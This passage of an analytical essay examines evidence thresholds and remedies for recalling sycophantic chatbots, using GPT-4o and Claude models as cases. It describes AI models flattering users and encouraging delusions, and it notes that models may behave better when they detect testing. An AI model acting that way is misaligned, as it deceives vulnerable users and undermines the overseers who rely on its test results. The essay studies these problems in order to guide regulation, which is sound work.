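This equals OpenAI's 0.15 per cent if w is about five and a half weeks. If half of them told ChatGPT, w would need to be about 11 weeks. Both values are plausible, so the published figure is roughly what one might see if the model had no effect. But if the true average is three weeks and everyone tells ChatGPT, the expected share is only 0.08 per cent, and the model could be responsible for some of the rest.

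Suicides among users are also hard to attribute to the model. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 would die each year, or 1,400 a week, and some would have talked to the model shortly before, even if it had no effect on any of them.

Detection errors add to the difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose 400,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and its system detects 80 per cent of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, that adds 240,000 people, which brings the total to OpenAI's figure of 560,000. If the rate of false alarms doubled, the total would rise to 800,000 even if no more users became ill.

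To show that a model has an effect, a regulator would have to compare similar people using different models. Suppose a company randomly gives 10 million users a flattering version and another 10 million a more honest one. If 7,700 users of the flattering version and 7,000 of the others show signs of psychosis in a week, the effect would be clear, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 120 (the square root of 7,700 + 7,000), not 700. With 100,000 users in each group, the numbers would be 77 and 70, and the regulator couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. Only a company with a very large service could run such a comparison, so a regulator needs the power to demand one or to obtain data from past rollouts.

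Even with random assignment, people may confide more in a warmer model, which would reveal more illness without causing any. The comparison should therefore include outcomes outside the chat, such as hospital admissions among users who agree to share their records.

### Scores on behavioural tests

A test set in advance, such as counting how often a model's verdict changes with the user's hopes, can detect a harmful tendency before anyone is hurt. The result doesn't depend on complaints or the rate of mental illness among users. Outsiders can also run such tests. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas.

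But a test score can't show how many people a harmful trait injures, and short tests miss dangers that develop slowly. OpenAI acknowledges that warning signs can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a pass mark would be less precise than it looked.

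The choice of questions matters just as much. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes any later model look better. On the mental-health test, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. If two equally good models each fail a different tenth of all questions, then on a test of only the questions the first model failed, the first scores zero and the second close to 100 per cent.

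OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o on difficult mental-health conversations, and they found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new model. This is better evidence that a safer model was possible. For real traffic, OpenAI published only the improvement since August (65 per cent fewer undesired replies), not the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people still receive them.

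A company that knew the regulator's test questions could train its model to answer them well without changing how it behaved elsewhere. It could also submit a default version that was less flattering than the setting most users chose. Some models may also detect when they are being tested and behave better. A regulator can make this harder by keeping its questions secret, changing them often and testing through ordinary accounts under the settings people use.

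### Experiments that show harm

A randomised experiment provides the best evidence that a model changes what people believe or do. It can reveal effects too small for any user to notice, such as the slight loss of satisfaction with other people in the three-week trial. But it can easily miss rare injuries. If none of 1,000 participants suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 300 people among 100,000 devoted users (the upper 95 per cent limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants).

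Researchers can't ethically give a flattering model to people with delusions and wait to see what happens, so the most vulnerable users are usually missing from experiments. A good trial also takes months, and the company may replace the model before it ends.

A company that wants a reassuring result can fund short trials on healthy adults, deny independent researchers access, or argue that a damaging study tested an older version. It can also demand more proof than the decision needs. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that a study of heavy users led researchers at OpenAI to suggest reminders to take a break. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later. They may have been right about the study, but a reminder barely inconveniences users, so much weaker evidence would have justified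 it than a recall would require.

### A sudden change after an update

When a model's behaviour changes abruptly after an update, it can be compared with the previous version. Much the same people use the product before and after, so a jump in unwarranted agreement is unlikely to come from the users. Using such a jump as a recall trigger would have caught the April 2025 update within days. It would not have caught the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which most of the lawsuits concern, because a fault present from the start causes no jump.

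The comparison also needs consistent data. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. But the study covered only conversations on which users had chosen to leave feedback, and the kind of user who does so may have changed, so it doesn't attribute the increase to the new models. Running the same test on both versions would avoid this problem.

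A company can get around a rule about sudden changes by making gradual ones. If the threshold is a rise of three percentage points per update, five updates that each add two points would raise the rate by ten points without reaching it. The regulator should therefore also compare each version with one from a year earlier. Companies can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model, for example by rewriting the system prompt or rerouting conversations.

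*Silent Updates* (2026) proposes that companies disclose such changes within a fixed period. It also proposes a full re-evaluation if an update significantly changes which requests a model refuses or how capable it is, but only new documentation if the model's general behaviour drifts. A rise in sycophancy would probably count as drift, which seems too lenient after what happened in April 2025.

### Published proposals

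O'Brien and colleagues want AI companies to decide before a release what evidence will make them act. In their example, a company calls an emergency meeting and moves most users to an older model once there is proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Some restrictions would take effect automatically, but staff could also act when no threshold had been met. The paper cites Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any worker stop the production line. OpenAI's uneasy testers had no comparable mechanism in April 2025.

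Their scheme concerns catastrophes, where one confirmed case may be enough to justify a recall. It is less helpful for sycophancy, because every chatbot sometimes flatters users. Some AI ethicists propose setting moral limits for AI and recalling any system that crosses them, much as makers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car may operate, such as a maximum rainfall. Their main example is Galactica, a scientific model that invented references and that Meta withdrew after three days in 2022. This proposal has the same weakness, because every chatbot would have to be recalled if any breach were enough.

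Other proposals come closer to a graduated response. *The Last Vote* (2025) would let a safety committee require assessments, design changes or audits when a risk score exceeds 0.6, and order a temporary suspension when it exceeds 0.8. These thresholds are less precise than they look, because the score depends on how much weight different groups give to each risk, and tests of the framework on past failures are still only planned. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would let an authority suspend or revoke a system's permission to operate if a serious incident occurred, the company's evidence proved inaccurate, or the system changed beyond what the authority had approved. The last two grounds would be useful against a company that games its tests.

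*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says the strength of the evidence needed should depend on the seriousness of the consequences, and that institutions should specify in advance which failures, complaints and changes require a new assessment. In their December 2025 letter, the state attorneys general asked companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to sycophantic outputs, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Neither proposal sets a numerical threshold for sycophancy.

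### Acting too early and too late

A regulator that waits for certainty leaves people exposed to a dangerous model, while one that acts on a suspicion may take a harmless model away from people who depend on it. How much evidence it should require depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model in use for another year would do $40 million more harm than withdrawing it, and that wrongly withdrawing a safe one would cost its users $60 million. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, an order is worthwhile when

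p × 40 > (1 − p) × 60

which means when p is above 60 per cent. If the danger were six times as great, at $240 million, 20 per cent would be enough.

An inquiry needs much less evidence than a recall because it takes nothing away from users. If an inquiry costs $2 million and would settle the question in time to prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when p × 40 > 2, that is, when p is above 5 per cent. Recalls and inquiries therefore need separate thresholds. A shared threshold of 5 per cent would lead to the recall of many safe models, and one of 60 per cent would prevent inquiries that could have supplied the missing evidence.

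The low threshold for opening an inquiry can be set too low. If a regulator tests ten models every month and investigates any result that luck alone would produce 5 per cent of the time, it will open about six pointless inquiries a year. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention to alarms.

### A two-stage trigger

In the following scheme, the numbers are illustrative. A regulator would open an inquiry if any one of these things happened:

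- Within 90 days, it received five credible reports of serious injury in which the chat logs show the model encouraging a delusion or a dangerous plan.
- The model's verdict followed the user's hopes at least five percentage points more often than a reference model's did.
- That rate rose by three points after an update, or by five points within a year.
- A sound randomised experiment found that the model harmed its users.

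For a recall order, the regulator's own secret tests would have to confirm the harmful tendency, and there would have to be evidence of serious injury. That evidence could be a higher injury rate among the model's users than among similar users of another model, or a conclusion by independent reviewers that the model had probably contributed to at least ten injuries. Allowing the reviewers' conclusion as evidence matters because a company may never have run a comparison large enough to show a difference in injury rates.

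Suppose a company with 100 million weekly users releases an update. In 2,000 pairs of test questions, the new version changes its verdict to suit the user 10 per cent of the time, while the reference model does so 4 per cent of the time. This six-point gap is more than seven times what chance would typically produce, so an inquiry opens. Clinicians who don't know which version wrote the replies then read 1,000 conversations from each version in which the user shows signs of delusion. They find that the new version encouraged the delusion in 80 conversations and the old one in 30.

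If 0.07 per cent of the company's users show such signs each week, that is 70,000 people, and the extra 5 per cent means that about 3,500 more of them receive encouragement. This doesn't prove that anyone was injured, so the reviewers examine 30 reported injuries. If they conclude that the model probably contributed to 12, the regulator may order a withdrawal. If they find only four such cases, the regulator can publish its findings and keep the inquiry open, but it can't order a withdrawal.

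The April 2025 update would probably have met the lower bar, but OpenAI rolled it back before any inquiry could have finished. The ordinary version of GPT-4o would probably have met that bar by the end of 2025, given the number of lawsuits over deaths. It is unknown whether the ordinary version would have met the higher bar, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of injuries among users of different models.

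## Remedies short of full withdrawal

Evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't always justify switching it off. A company or regulator can choose from at least seven weaker measures, which the table lists from mildest to strongest. Few have published results for sycophancy, so the table's ratings are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Hazard removed | What users keep | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
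| Warning | Little | Everything | Ignore it |
| Honest default, with flattery as an option | Some, mainly among casual users | Nearly everything | Turn the option on |
| Rerouting risky conversations | Much in an obvious crisis, little elsewhere | Most everyday conversation | Present the topic as fiction |
| Age limit | Most for the minors it catches, none for adults | Everything, for adults | Give a false age |
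| Access for screened users only | Most for people it excludes | Everything, for a few | Lie during screening |
| Retraining | Possibly most | Depends on whether warmth survives | Instruct the new model to flatter |
| Phased retirement | All of the model's own hazard, but only at the end | Time to adapt | Move to a substitute |

### Warnings and settings

A warning tells users about a danger and leaves the choice to them. In 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Anthropic shows a banner with helplines when a classifier, a small model that scans conversations, detects talk of suicide or self-harm. Neither measure addresses sycophancy. A warning about sycophancy would appear when someone asks about medicine or money, and suggest arguing the opposite position in a new chat. But a user who is enjoying an answer has a reason to ignore the warning, and a user with a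 paranoid delusion may decide that it is part of the conspiracy.

A company can also make the honest version the default and offer flattery as an option. OpenAI's existing controls for style, warmth and emoji are meant to change the model's tone but not its judgement. Soon after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI made the model say things like "good question" more often. The company's internal tests found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

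Settings also leave users some control. Earlier research that Lai reviews suggests that people adapt better to changes they can opt into. But a setting that allows flattery should turn off automatically when the user asks about something like medication.

### Rerouting and age limits

OpenAI has not shown how much rerouting sensitive messages to safer models helped. It reported in October 2025 that poor replies in such conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent, but it had also retrained GPT-5.

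A model that takes over mid-conversation also has to continue from what the first model said. Anthropic tested something similar in 2025 by having newer Claude models continue real conversations from older ones. When users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time. In a separate test for sycophancy, it changed course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time. Some conversations in the second test may have needed no correction, but the gap suggests that rerouting works better for handling a crisis than for correcting sycophancy.

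Flattery also tends to build up gradually. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in simulated conversations of five exchanges and found that 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a router that looks at each message separately could miss many of them. Rerouting is unpopular too. Of the posts in Wu's study that demanded an end to rerouting and similar interventions, 39 per cent also complained that GPT-4o had no equivalent.

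An age limit keeps minors away from a model or gives them a different version. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI admits teenagers, but in December 2025 it published separate principles for how its models should treat them. By the end of January 2026, it had introduced software in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited those chats, initially to two hours a day.

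Teenagers can get round these limits by borrowing an adult's account. An effective age limit might have protected Adam Raine, who was 16, but it would not have protected Stein-Erik Soelberg or his mother, who were both adults.

### Screened and legacy access

A screened scheme limits a model to people whose benefit seems to justify the risk, as the rules on Lotronex did for that drug. Neither of the two best-known arrangements for keeping old AI models available screens for risk. One of them, OpenAI's legacy access to GPT-4o in 2025, depended on payment.

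Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and to developers who ask for it. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model partly because many users loved its character. It doesn't promise the same for other models, because the cost rises with each one it keeps running.

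Screening users for risk would be difficult. A questionnaire about mental illness is easy to answer falsely, and searching people's past conversations for signs of delusion is intrusive. Even a good screen would exclude some of the most attached users, who would then lose the model suddenly.

Charging for legacy access is a particularly poor way to screen users, because the people most willing to pay are often the most attached to the model. Legacy access can therefore keep the model available to the people most at risk from it. But abrupt removal may also hurt these people most, as Replika's users showed, and some may move to a more dangerous product.

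In the earlier invented example of substitution, withdrawing the old model would raise injuries from 20 a year to 32.5 if the most devoted tenth of users all moved to the dangerous substitute, but lower them to 5 if they all accepted the safer successor. Keeping the old model for those users alone would result in 12.5 injuries a year. Legacy access is therefore safer than full withdrawal if more than about 27 per cent of them would move to the substitute.

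Nobody has measured that share for GPT-4o, and the calculation leaves out grief. It still suggests treating legacy access as a transition. The company should close access to new users, keep rerouting turned on and announce an end date at the start. OpenAI didn't announce one when it restored GPT-4o.

### Retraining the trait away

Retraining is meant to remove the defect and keep the rest of the model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one attempt. An automated grader checked about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when they did not.

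Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships in which the user applied the same kinds of pressure. The model in training gave two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice and improved on other topics too. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

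OpenAI has also made progress by retraining. It reported that GPT-5, at launch, gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. In the clinicians' comparison after the October retraining, GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer poor replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, and 42 per cent fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

A company that corrects only the last stage of training may leave much of the trait in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Pulipaka et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models. Most of it was present before the models learned from human preferences, and that stage often made little difference. The most flattering training data came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, so some of the blame moves from users' ratings to the company's choice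 of examples. Removing the flattering examples may not be enough, though. The paper cites two other 2026 studies in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophantic models.

### Whether warmth can survive

Retraining is a much better remedy if a model can lose its sycophancy and stay warm. The strongest evidence that these two aims conflict comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real chatbot answers rewritten to sound warmer but convey the same content. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion.

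They also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same answers. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone, and performance often fell as much as it did after warm training. They blame the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. But Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on much larger models, which may lose less of their ability in fine-tuning. Both results could be right, and the larger-model result is probably the better guide to commercial chatbots.

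Shi and colleagues then trained the models to use a different tone for each kind of question, including a firm one where sycophancy was a risk. One model, Llama, became less sycophantic and scored slightly higher for empathy, so the two aims don't always conflict. But the improvement in sycophancy was small. Llama resisted the user's view in 9.6 per cent of test questions, up from 3.7 per cent, and still deferred to it in the rest.

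Instructions alone had a larger effect in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. They scored sycophancy and coldness separately, defining coldness as ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user has shared. The table shows the share of scenarios that two of the models failed under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
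|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | At most 1.8% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

An order that only told a company to reduce sycophancy could therefore produce a cold model, which users would have good reason to hate. The balanced instructions removed well over half of the sycophancy in both models with no measured loss of warmth. The researchers wrote those instructions to score well on their own test, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a company can probably keep most of the warmth if it measures both traits.

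### Ending a model's service

If nothing milder works, the company can retire the model gradually. It should announce an end date and name a replacement. Wu points to software engineering, where companies first mark an interface as outdated, warn the developers who rely on it and remove it later. About 12 per cent of the #keep4o posts that made demands asked for a fair transition, including notice and time to move. Nearly half of those also said there was no equivalent model, so notice alone would not have satisfied the people who wrote them.

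Users also need a copy of their conversations. ChatGPT already lets people download theirs, which helps a novelist keep her drafts and may help someone recreate a companion elsewhere. An export can't reproduce the model's conversational style, and for a user with a delusion, it also preserves the harmful replies.

Some users will be distressed, and a company can prepare by training support staff and listing helplines in the announcement. In its January 2026 notice, OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would be frustrating but listed no helplines. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement as a trial, the model requested more support for people changing models, and Anthropic has since published a page of guidance for them.

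Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, considered this more than any other AI lab had done, but also wanted some form of continued access. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Keeping the weights also lets researchers test later whether a company was right to retire a model as dangerous.

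Neither OpenAI's notice nor Anthropic's commitments offer users an appeal. A workable appeal would let an independent reviewer extend a user's access to the model, but not overturn the finding that it was defective. Someone halfway through a book, or whose therapist advised a slower change, could ask for another month.

### Three invented cases

A writing app praises every poem. In tests, it rates a poem higher when the user claims to have written it, but no one has reported an injury. The company should make honest criticism the default, keep a clearly labelled "encouragement only" option, and correct the tendency in its next regular update. Rerouting or an age limit would be excessive.

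Suppose a general chatbot tells patients what they hope to hear about stopping their medicines, and reviewers link it to three serious injuries. The company should send medical questions to a safer model within days and retrain the chatbot within, say, 60 days. A regulator should then test the new version for sycophancy and coldness. Adults who already use the old version could keep it for another month for everything except medical questions. If the new version failed, the company would have to start retiring the model.

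Suppose a companion app encourages delusions, reviewers conclude that it probably contributed to 12 injuries, and two attempts at retraining have failed. The company should bar new users and minors the same day and start rerouting every conversation that shows signs of delusion. It should retire the model after 30 days, with no continued access for existing users, and provide a data export and trained support staff. The 30-day delay is defensible only if the rerouting works. If tests show that it misses most of the dangerous conversations, the company should switch the model off immediately and have the support staff on duty that night.
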